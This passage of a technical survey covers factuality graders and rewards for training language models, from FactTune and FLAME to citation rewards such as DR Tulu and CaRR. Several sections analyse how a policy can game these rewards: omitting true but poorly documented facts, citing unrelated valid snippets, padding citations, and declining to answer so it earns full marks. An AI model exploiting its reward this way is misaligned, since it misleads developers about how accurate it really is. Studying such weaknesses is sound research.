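Most of these studies asked whether a given passage supports a claim, which doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

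Valjakka and colleagues examined what happens when developers confuse whether an answer is true with whether the reference supports it. Suppose someone asks when a lighthouse was completed, and the reference answer is "1871". A model replies that it was completed in 1871 to a design by James Orr. The reply is correct, but a judge that tests for support will mark it as a hallucination because the reference doesn't mention Orr. Benchmarks meant to measure truth often use such judges. The researchers found that most of these judges' errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations.

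Changing the judge's prompt was part of the remedy. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with people improved when the prompt told the judge to look for contradictions and false details rather than for anything missing from the reference. The support prompt, which asked about missing details, misled even two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but to different degrees, so the researchers conclude that ability alone doesn't determine the size of the problem.

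OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares human judgements with those of a grader meant to check whether claims are true. The grader, a model with web access, extracted claims from answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use and looked for factual errors. People independently assessed the extracted claims and agreed with the grader on 75 per cent of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. It cites this as a reason to trust the grader.

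The 75 per cent agreement rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report the number of claims, the share that people judged false, or how often people agreed with each other. In the results OpenAI published for four models, the grader marked between 4.5 and 12.9 per cent of claims as incorrect. If people had found similar rates in the validation sample, a grader that marked every claim as correct would have agreed with them at least 87 per cent of the time. The validation sample may have contained many more errors than the published results, or people may have wrongly rejected a lot of true claims.

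The comparison between models is more reliable than the individual error rates. The grader found errors in 4.5 per cent of the claims by GPT-5's reasoning model and 12.7 per cent of those by its predecessor, o3. If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, the difference could be real even though neither figure is exact. The comparison would be less reliable if one model had learned to write errors that the grader misses.

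OpenAI used a different grader for its tests on public prompts, including those from FActScore. The model o3 listed the claims, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI gives no comparison with human verdicts alongside those results.

When OpenAI re-examined the disagreements, the results favoured the automatic grader, as they had in the SAFE and TREC studies. This consistent finding fits Wen and colleagues' evidence that people working under time limits accept many wrong answers. But SAFE's designers and OpenAI were judging their own tools, and all three studies re-examined only disagreements. If a grader and a person both trusted the same mistaken web page, they would agree, and no one would re-examine the claim.

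### Claims and subjects without validation

Apart from the SAFE and OpenAI comparisons, these studies mostly gave the judge its evidence, so their agreement figures measure only the final step of a checker. They don't include mistakes made in splitting the answer or searching for passages, so a developer can't work out the reliability of the whole process from them.

The evidence that automatic verdicts agree with people is weakest for specialist subjects. Results on ExpertQA were poor in both 2024 and 2026, and none of these studies reports separate figures for medicine or law, where a false claim could do the most harm. Nearly all the material is in English, which Ding and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

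AttributionBench, TREC and Leung and colleagues all label a claim unsupported whether the evidence contradicts it or doesn't mention it. High agreement with these labels therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell the two cases apart, as it must for a reward that penalises only contradictions, such as the one Chen, Asai and colleagues use.

The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the answers came from a system trained against the judge under test. TREC's answers came from systems that teams had built for a competition, Leung and colleagues' from a report they had altered by hand, and Wang and colleagues' from ordinary released models. Training against the judge may change the kinds of claims a policy writes, so a kappa measured before training may not hold afterwards.

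## Rewards for claims checked against retrieved evidence

Many models answer from memory without citing sources. To train such a model for factuality, developers convert a checker's verdicts into a training signal, such as a ranking of two answers or a score for one. The trained model still answers from memory, without the checker or its documents, so this training adds little to the knowledge stored in the model. It mostly changes which facts the model includes in its answers and how readily it answers that it doesn't know.

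### Preference pairs and labels from checker scores

The simplest approach is to rank a model's own answers by factual precision and use DPO to train it to prefer the more precise ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this with two small Llama models and called the method FactTune. The model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and FActScore measured the precision of each biography. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores became a training pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. This gave up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total. A second set used questions about medical conditions.

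DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair with precisions of 0.81 and 0.80 counts as much as a pair with 0.90 and 0.20. One wrong verdict can reverse the order of a close pair. The method still worked well on questions about new people and new medical conditions. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama-2 7B, as counted by FActScore.

| Model | Biographies: supported / unsupported | Precision | Medical: supported / unsupported | Precision |
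|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| After FactTune | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |

The 59 people in the biography test were not in the training set, so the model can't have learned facts about them there. Tian and colleagues suggest that models have some internal information about which of their statements are reliable, and that training teaches them to use it.

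People also counted the errors in answers from the Llama-1 version. For biographies, accuracy rose 26 points by the human count and 25 by FActScore. For medical answers, it rose 18 points by the human count and 27 by FActScore, so about a third of the FActScore gain did not appear in the human count. The human checkers worked from a named Wikipedia article, so they could catch a wrong verdict from the judging model but not a mistake in Wikipedia.

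FactTune also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 rated most of them less conversational than before, and the events in some biographies were no longer in a natural order. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, wanted to improve factuality while training a general assistant, which also gets requests for fiction, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

The researchers first tested where the chosen answers should come from. Llama-2 7B wrote more accurate biographies when it could retrieve documents (55 per cent precision, against 39 per cent from memory), but after DPO training to prefer those answers to its own, its precision without retrieval fell from 35.7 to 23.5 per cent. They think the retrieved answers contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to make claims it had no basis for. When they instead trained it on its own answers, ranked by FActScore, precision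 rose from 37.9 to 41.6 per cent. The later methods in this section also learn from the model's own answers.

FLAME applies this to Llama-2 70B in several steps:

1. The model sorts instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't.
2. For the factual ones, it first learns to imitate answers from its own pre-trained version. For the others, it imitates answers written by people.
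3. It then samples four answers to each new instruction. A checker finds the most and least precise answers to the factual ones, and these become a DPO pair.
4. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers differ by more than half a point in helpfulness on a five-point scale.
5. They mix the remaining pairs with ordinary pairs ranked by helpfulness.

A model trained first on human-written answers and then on helpfulness pairs alone wrote biographies with an average of 24.6 supported and 35.0 unsupported claims. With FLAME, the averages were 25.9 and 28.5, and precision rose from 42.3 to 47.9 per cent. In a test of general helpfulness, FLAME's answers won 51.2 per cent of comparisons with the first model's. With factuality pairs alone, precision was similar (47.1 per cent), but the model's answers won only 40.8 per cent of comparisons.

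*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used labels instead of pairs. It extends Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "chosen" or "rejected" label for each answer. An answer is chosen if its $F_1@100$ exceeds 0.75, so even an answer without errors needs more than 60 claims. FactAlign also labels each sentence, marking it as chosen only if the checker supports every claim in it, and gives the sentence labels twice the weight of the answer labels. The researchers repeated the process three times, with new questions and answers each time, so the labels stayed partly up to date as the policy changed. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-scored a released FactAlign model, its $F_1@100$ was 2.7 points higher than that of the model it started from.

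In the GRPO example, the four lighthouse answers had precisions of 2/4 for the original, 1/3 for the one without the height, and 2/3 each for the one without the designer's name and the one without the closing date. FactTune would use five of the six possible pairs, because two answers tie. FLAME would keep one pair, in which the rejected answer leaves out the false height. FactAlign would reject all four answers for having too few claims. It would also reject the original's opening sentence, because no passage names the designer. This would make the correct completion date in that sentence less likely too.

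Two later methods try to make the training signal more precise. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one, so training does not reinforce mistakes in a generally good answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct ordinary preference pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual.

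### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (ICML 2026) used a checker for on-policy training to find out whether a suitable reward could teach a model to reason about facts. Developers had trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, mainly on mathematics and programming. These models had lower factual precision than similar models without this training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 44.7 per cent on six sets of questions, against 55.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

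Their reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \text{ judged better than } y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,],$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the number of claims the checker extracted, and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model's answer to the same question. The policy must mark where its reasoning ends and its answer begins. If it doesn't, the reward is −1. The checker reads only the answer.

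The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. This avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, and it lowers the score of very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50, while an answer with ten supported claims out of ten scores 0.91.

The second term rewards detail. Because of the logarithm, going from 5 to 10 supported claims adds more than going from 45 to 50. The size of the reward depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 24 to 30 supported claims adds about 0.002, as much as raising precision by 0.2 percentage points.

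The last term rewards relevance and general quality. A language model writes a reference answer to the question, then judges whether the policy's answer is better. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the policy's answer wins and 0 otherwise. With $\mu = 0.1$, a win is worth as much as ten points of precision. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers also trained as the policy.

Their main model used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so its reward had no separate term for detail. A version with $\lambda = 0.01$ made more supported claims but had slightly lower precision and a lower win rate.

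Llama 4 generated 7,000 training questions, modelled on real chatbot requests and on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed factual answers. The policy was first trained on 3,000 of them to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question, which taught it the format and made later training more stable. GRPO used the other 4,000.

The researchers cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes to under five seconds by sending all the sentences to the claim extractor at once, running the Google searches in parallel, and judging all the claims in one batch. The faster checker ran eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 GPUs. Training the policy and sampling its answers took another 40.

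The table compares the starting model with the trained one. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Question set | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
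| Factory, hard questions | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Published average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on every set. The average number of unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8, while supported claims rose by 23 per cent according to the published averages. However, the six starting figures for supported claims average 24.1, which would make the rise 20 per cent. Much of this increase came from the hard Factory questions, and there was almost none on LongFact or FAVA.

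DPO reached nearly the same precision, 67.8 per cent, but its answers won only 37.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting model's. On-policy training probably explains only part of GRPO's higher win rate, because the GRPO reward also included the relevance judge, while the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone. When GRPO was trained on precision alone, its win rate was 43.5 per cent, so the relevance term seems to account for about two thirds of the gap between the two methods.

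No people checked these results, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues list as a limitation. They used different judging models for training and for the final test, so the policy is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one judge. However, a policy that learned to leave out true but poorly documented facts would score better on both versions of VeriScore.

### A yes-or-no reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a reward of 1 for an answer without contradictions and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-32B, an open model, checks the whole answer for conflicts with eight retrieved passages, without splitting the answer into claims. This let them process answers two to four times as fast as with a VeriScore reward.

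They collected the documents before training. Their questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each question, they searched Google using the answer in the dataset, saved up to ten pages, and dropped the question if they found fewer than three. Because the searches used another model's answers, the pages may not cover details that the policy invents.

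The researchers trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and for a version they trained with VeriScore as the reward.

| Test | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, hallucination rate | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| WildHallucinations, hallucination rate | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of these two long-form tests | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
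| PopQA, wrong answers | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, wrong answers | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval, answer quality | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of general skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The paper's headline figures mix relative reductions with percentage-point reductions. The 39.3 per cent reduction in hallucinations is relative to the starting rate, since the long-form average fell by 24.4 points from 61.9 per cent. The introduction gives a fall from 76.2 to 45.8 per cent for long-form answers, but those figures cover only biographies. The abstract also reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, which are sets of short questions. Those figures are percentage-point reductions, and the relative reductions are 62 and 43 per cent.

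The hallucination rate for long answers is the share of claims for which a checker found no support. This measure is stricter than the training reward, which penalised only contradictions, so the policy improved on a measure it was not directly trained on.

The binary reward did only slightly better than VeriScore on the larger model's long answers, and nearly all of the difference came from biographies. The gap was wider on the smaller model, at 37.7 against 46.9 per cent. The clearest difference was on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost almost a quarter of its score. But the researchers describe the VeriScore version as rewarding VeriScore's verdicts, and they mention no relevance judge like the one in Meta's reward. The comparison therefore shows a problem with rewarding claim verdicts alone, and is weaker evidence about the full three-part formula.

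In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all the claims it removed were unsupported, as the average number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

The policy also learned to say "I don't know", which earns full reward because it doesn't contradict any document. Out of every 100 PopQA questions, the original model got about 20 right and 71 wrong, and declined to answer 8. After training, it got 18 right and 27 wrong, and declined 55. When the researchers told both versions to make their best guess, accuracy was 20.2 per cent before training and 20.6 per cent after, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

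The exact solution to the training objective suggests why a binary reward might do less damage to other skills. Under a binary reward, the solution multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so a detailed answer and a plain one that both pass keep their relative probabilities. A continuous reward favours any answer with a slightly higher score. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for Qwen3-8B, the probability of an answer that scores 0.80 would be multiplied by a factor about 22,000 times larger than that of one that scores 0.79. Real training stops far short of that solution but moves the policy in the same direction. Even with the binary reward, the policy learned to write very short answers when the KL penalty was too weak.

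The stability may come partly from the researchers' rule of ending training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 per cent on any general skills test. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by well over 10 per cent, so they may not have applied the rule to it in the same way.

A binary reward also gives little information when answers are long or the policy is weak. If each of 45 claims has a 2 per cent chance of contradicting a document, and the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of answers pass. If the chance is 10 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent pass. A group in which every answer gets the same reward gives GRPO no training signal, so at the higher error rate most of the checking would be wasted.

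The next table scores some possible lighthouse answers under both rewards. The continuous scores use $\lambda = 0.01$ and leave out the relevance term.

| Answer | $F$ | $T$ | Continuous reward | Binary reward | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Without the closing date | 2 | 3 | 0.51 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Completion date and height | 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
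| Designer and completion date | 1 | 2 | 0.34 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "I don't know much about it" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | No claims |

Among the answers that make claims, the continuous reward gives its lowest score to the only one whose claims are all true, because no passage names the designer. It gives its highest score to an answer with a false height. The relevance term could add 0.1 to the true answer's score, but that answer would still be far behind. The binary reward treats the designer's name fairly but gives the last four answers the same score. Whether the policy then writes a useful answer or declines depends largely on what it tended to do before training.

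Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter binary score, which is 1 only if the reference material supports every claim. The answer with the designer's name would score 0. They also subtracted up to 0.2 from answers that contained little information, to discourage short answers, and up to another 0.2 for faults such as repetition or garbled text.

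On LongFact questions, training raised the claim accuracy of their Qwen3-4B model from 89.9 to 97.3 per cent, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. Correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 14, so the model lost some accurate detail despite the penalty. On FActScore's biographies, the share of answers without an unsupported claim rose from 5 to 44 per cent. A refusal counts as correct on this measure, and the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30 per cent of those questions, so refusals may account for most of the increase.

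### Rewards that don't search during training

Some researchers gather the evidence before training or do without it. Tian and colleagues tested a version of FactTune that uses no documents. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A small Llama model answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Each biography's average claim score then determines its ranking for DPO.

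Rewarding Llama-2 for consistency raised its precision on biographies from 70.1 to 84.6 per cent, compared with 89.5 per cent when Wikipedia supplied the evidence. The number of correct claims fell slightly, whereas it rose by 40 per cent with Wikipedia. Because the method scores consistency, a mistake that the model makes every time receives the highest score.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use documents, but only before training. Their method, KLCF, tries to make a policy state more of what its base model already knows, and less of what the base model gets wrong. For each question, they prepare the reward as follows:

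1. The base model writes eight answers, and a smaller model extracts their claims.
2. A checker compares each claim with ten documents from a copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
3. The supported claims become a checklist for the question, after the researchers remove duplicates and unimportant items.
4. The supported and refuted claims also become training data for a small *truthfulness model*, which learns to score claims without looking anything up.

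During training, a model compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If $C$, $D$ and $M$ are the numbers of consistent, contradicted and missing items, the two checklist rewards are

$$R_{\mathrm{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+D+M}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

The truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer, including those not on the checklist, and the average becomes another reward. In the best version, this third reward had a weight of 1/2 and each checklist reward had a weight of 1/4. The researchers also added smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

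This recall, unlike recall at $K$, depends on which facts an answer contains, so adding trivial statements doesn't raise it unless they are on the list. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B trained from the base model. The last three columns are for LongFact, and the win rate is against the base model.

| Reward | FActScore precision | Recall at 64 | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
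| None (base model) | 46.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 72.9% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% |

With the checklist alone, the policy's answers contained more information but were hardly more accurate. Training with the truthfulness model alone gave the highest precision, but the resulting answers usually lost to the base model's. The full reward did well on both measures, though a 94.6 per cent win rate is less impressive against a base model that has not been trained as an assistant. KLCF won 79.3 per cent of comparisons when training started from a fine-tuned model.

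In that second setting, a simpler reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims came close to KLCF. It gave a LongFact recall of 65.2 per cent and a precision of 75.7 per cent, compared with 66.8 and 78.3 per cent for KLCF. KLCF's larger advantage may be its speed. In a test on 50 answers with parallel processing, it took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. Preparing the checklists and training the reward models took about 20 hours, but developers can reuse them in later runs.

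KLCF can also preserve errors from the preparation stage. Suppose the base model's eight lighthouse answers contain the same four claims as before, and the Wikipedia copy contains the same evidence. The completion date and the false height would go on the checklist, so the reward would train the policy to include the wrong height. The closing date would be used to train the truthfulness model as an example of a false claim. The designer's name would be left out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. This is fairer than calling it an error, but the truthfulness model would have to estimate its score from similar claims. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't teach the policy new facts and that the base model's knowledge may be wrong or incomplete. They rely on the Wikipedia check to correct that knowledge.

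A checklist can also come from a source other than the policy's own base model. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) lists the information that a good answer to each question should contain, using a reference document when one is available, and rewards the policy for covering it. Such a list could include the lighthouse's designer even if the base model never mentioned him. However, the FLAME experiment showed that pushing a model to state facts it doesn't know can make it invent more.

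*Features as Rewards* (2026) looks for signs of error in the model's internal activations, using small classifiers called *probes*. Gemini 2.5 Pro creates the probes' training data by picking out the factual claims in an answer, searching the web, and labeling each claim as supported or hallucinated. One probe learns to find the claims, and another learns to predict Gemini's labels. During its own training, the policy proposes ways to deal with passages the probes have flagged, and gets a reward based on the probes' assessment of each proposal.

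The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, training could change those activations to raise the reward without making the text more accurate. Using a frozen copy prevents this, but the policy can still learn to write false claims that the probes score as true.

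## Rewards for citations that support the text

A model that searches before it answers can cite what it found, so its reward can depend on whether those sources support each claim. Researchers first tried this kind of reward on summaries, where the source text comes with the task.

### Summaries and early citation rewards

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit and colleagues (2023) used an entailment classifier's score as a reward for summaries that contain only what their articles support. A summary can score well by copying a sentence from the article, so the researchers also checked whether summaries became less informative or closer to the original wording. Human raters found the summaries more faithful to their articles. The classifier's own scores would have been weak evidence of this, because the policy was trained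 to raise them.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to cite several passages in one answer. They rewarded citation recall and citation precision separately, using ALCE's definitions, so the rewards distinguish a superfluous citation from missing support.

More recent citation rewards are for *deep research agents*, models that run their own searches, read the results and write a long report with citations.

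### DR Tulu's citation reward

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to search the web and scientific papers and answer open-ended questions. Most of the training signal came from *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. A language model writes the first criteria after searching for information on the question, then adds more during training by comparing the policy's latest answers. A judging model scores each answer on each criterion.

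A separate citation reward checks the links between claims and sources. The policy cites by wrapping a claim in a tag that contains the identifier of a snippet it has retrieved. The reward process then works as follows:

1. Extract the claims from the answer, with the identifiers cited for each.
2. Calculate the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet. This is the format score, $R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$.
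3. For each cited claim, join its snippets and ask the judge whether they support the claim fully ($r = 1$), partially ($r = 0.5$) or not at all ($r = 0$).
4. For each uncited claim, ask whether it needs a citation. If it does, $r = 0$; otherwise $r = 1$.
5. Ask whether the joined snippets are relevant to the claim ($p = 1$) or not ($p = 0$). Uncited claims get $p = 1$.
6. Combine $r$ and $p$ for each claim, average over all claims, and add the format score.

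The last step uses

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\mathrm{fmt}},$$

where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average of $f(c)$, and $f(c)$ is zero if $r$ and $p$ are both zero. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward and kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Step 2 guards against invented references, which, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out, can make support scores look better than they should.

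Suppose an agent's answer about the lighthouse contains four claims and three citations.

| Claim | Citation | $r$ | $p$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse dates from 1871 | Snippet A, which gives 1871 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is a round granite tower, 31 metres high | Snippet B, which describes a round tower of 31 metres but doesn't mention granite | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The lighthouse closed in 1988 | Identifier C, which matches no retrieved snippet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
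| James Orr designed it | None, though the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average of $f$ is 0.42. Two of the three identifiers are valid, so the format score is 0.67. The citation reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.52. The next table shows how the reward would change if the policy changed one thing.

| Change to the answer | Average of $f$ | Valid identifiers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
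| None | 0.42 | 2 of 3 | 0.52 |
| Leave out the designer's name | 0.56 | 2 of 3 | 0.60 |
| Cite a real but unrelated snippet for the closing date | 0.42 | 3 of 3 | 0.65 |
| Find and cite a page that names the designer | 0.67 | 3 of 4 | 0.70 |
| Leave out the closing date and its citation | 0.56 | 2 of 2 | 0.73 |

A model that answers from memory can only avoid the penalty for the designer's name by leaving it out. An agent can also look for a page that names him, and this reward gives a higher score for doing so. But the policy also gains 0.13 by replacing an invalid identifier with an unrelated snippet, which doesn't help the reader.

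The relevance score $p$ has almost no effect. If the snippets support even part of a claim, they are relevant, so $p$ is 1. If they support none of it, $r$ is 0 and so is $f$, whatever $p$ is. A cited claim therefore scores 1, 0.67 or 0 unless the judge's scores are inconsistent. Because the judge reads all of a claim's snippets together, adding an irrelevant citation to a good one doesn't lower the score, though it would lower ALCE's precision.

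Zhu and colleagues' prompts also define support loosely. A claim is "fully supported" if the snippet backs most of its information, and partially supported if the snippet backs more than half and omits or contradicts a small part. A claim with one wrong date can therefore count as partially supported and earn 0.67, though it would fail the standard that Liu and colleagues gave their human annotators.

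Their format score is more demanding than DR Tulu's. It multiplies the share of valid identifiers by the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful (at least four words and 18 characters). The policy gets 70 per cent of the result, plus up to 10 per cent for spreading its citations through the text and up to 20 per cent for citing as many as six different snippets. If the cited claims in the lighthouse answer are all long enough, its reward falls from 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.48, depending on the spread. An answer that cites only the two sources it needs can't get full marks, so the score rewards adding citations that the reader doesn't need.

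Zhu and colleagues give the citation reward a weight of 0.2 in their total reward and the rubric a weight of 0.5. The remaining 0.3 rewards correct formatting and enough searching. The rubric matters because the citation reward, like factual precision, doesn't measure completeness.

Rubrics can also catch some factual errors. Zhu and colleagues build theirs from documents collected before training, so a criterion can state a fact the answer should contain. To test this, they replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. Their rubrics scored the original above the altered version in 93.9 per cent of cases, compared with 86.8 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote after running a search on the question.

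### What the citation term adds

DR Tulu's citations improved considerably during reinforcement learning. The table shows citation precision and recall on a set of questions about scientific literature. The figures in the two middle rows come from Zhu and colleagues and are for earlier versions of the model.

| Stage of training | Citation reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 65.3% | 51.6% |
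| Step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Step 1,900 | Off | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Step 4,000 | On again since step 3,350 | 90.5% | 71.6% |

Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after 650 steps because it had levelled off and the many calls to the judge were slowing training. They turned it back on near the end because citation quality had dropped. Precision returned to its earlier level, but recall finished 4.5 points below its level at step 1,000.

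To test whether the citation reward was needed, they trained two copies of the step-650 model for another 650 steps, one with the reward and one without. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 on four sets of questions, and the copy without it averaged 61.2. They conclude that the rubrics, not the citation reward, produced most of the improvement.

That conclusion may hold for the overall quality of the answers, but the test is weaker evidence about citations. Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and the researchers report only overall scores, which on the scientific questions were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. The overall score matches the average of four measures, two of them for citations, so better content could offset worse citations. The later drop in citation quality suggests that the reward helps to maintain good citations even after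 a model has learned to write them. To find out how much the reward contributes, researchers would have to train a model without it from the start.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments don't settle this either. They compared different ways of writing the rubrics and kept the citation reward the same throughout.

### Citations that lead to the answer

An agent can support every claim it makes and still fail to justify its conclusion. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) to address this problem. The reward applies to questions whose short, known answers take several linked searches to find.

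Suppose the question is "Which lighthouse did the engineer of Marlow pier design in the parish where the naturalist Ada Penn was born?" Before training, a model splits the question into statements with unnamed parts:

- The engineer built Marlow pier.
- The engineer designed the lighthouse.
- The lighthouse stands in the parish.
- Ada Penn was born in the parish.

During training, a judge first checks whether the agent's final response names the engineer, the lighthouse and the parish. A statement fails if any of its parts is still unnamed. The judge then reads the material the agent retrieved from its cited pages, up to 20 pages, and decides which statements that material fully supports. Finally, a supported statement counts only if it connects to the agent's answer through a chain of supported statements, each sharing a named part with the next.

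Say the agent answers "Farrow Point", names James Orr and the parish, and cites pages that support three of the four statements, all but the second. The process can get from Farrow Point to the parish and then to Ada Penn's birth. But no supported statement connects Farrow Point to Orr, so the statement about the pier doesn't count and the score is 2/4.

The agent's total reward is

$$R = R_o\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{R}_r),$$

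where $R_o$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{R}_r$ is the CaRR score divided by the highest score in the group of sampled answers. If another answer in the group supported and connected all four statements, the Farrow Point answer would earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, provided it was correct. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way and tested them on four sets of difficult search questions. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy across the four sets, calculated from the published results. In these tests, the model could use twice as much text as in training.

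| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for a correct answer only | 28.7% |
| Full CaRR reward | 36.6% |
| CaRR without the check for named parts | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the check for connections | 31.9% |
| CaRR credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Rewarding only correct answers lowered accuracy in this test. The researchers' case studies suggest that this reward taught the agent to settle on an answer that fitted the last few clues without checking the others. Without the check for connections, the agent learned to name things that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with its answer. Giving wrong answers partial credit did the most harm, because early in training it often made those answers more likely.

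CaRR also improved the larger model, which scored 6.0 points higher on average than the same model trained only on correct answers. On a set of questions that every version of the larger model got right, CaRR raised the average number of supported and connected statements from 4.0 to 5.2, out of 10.1. Even with CaRR, the model's citations did not establish about half of what the questions required.

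Zhang and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts on support by hand for 164 statements from ten of the larger model's search runs and found that 95.1 per cent were correct. All ten runs were from before the model was trained against the judge.

CaRR depends on a question that can be split into statements the evidence has to support. "Tell me about the lighthouse at Farrow Point" can't be split this way, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions. The larger model wrote better reports after CaRR training, scoring 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench compared with 39.3 after training on correct answers alone. But those scores cover comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following, so they don't show that the reports' citations improved.

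### Longer searches

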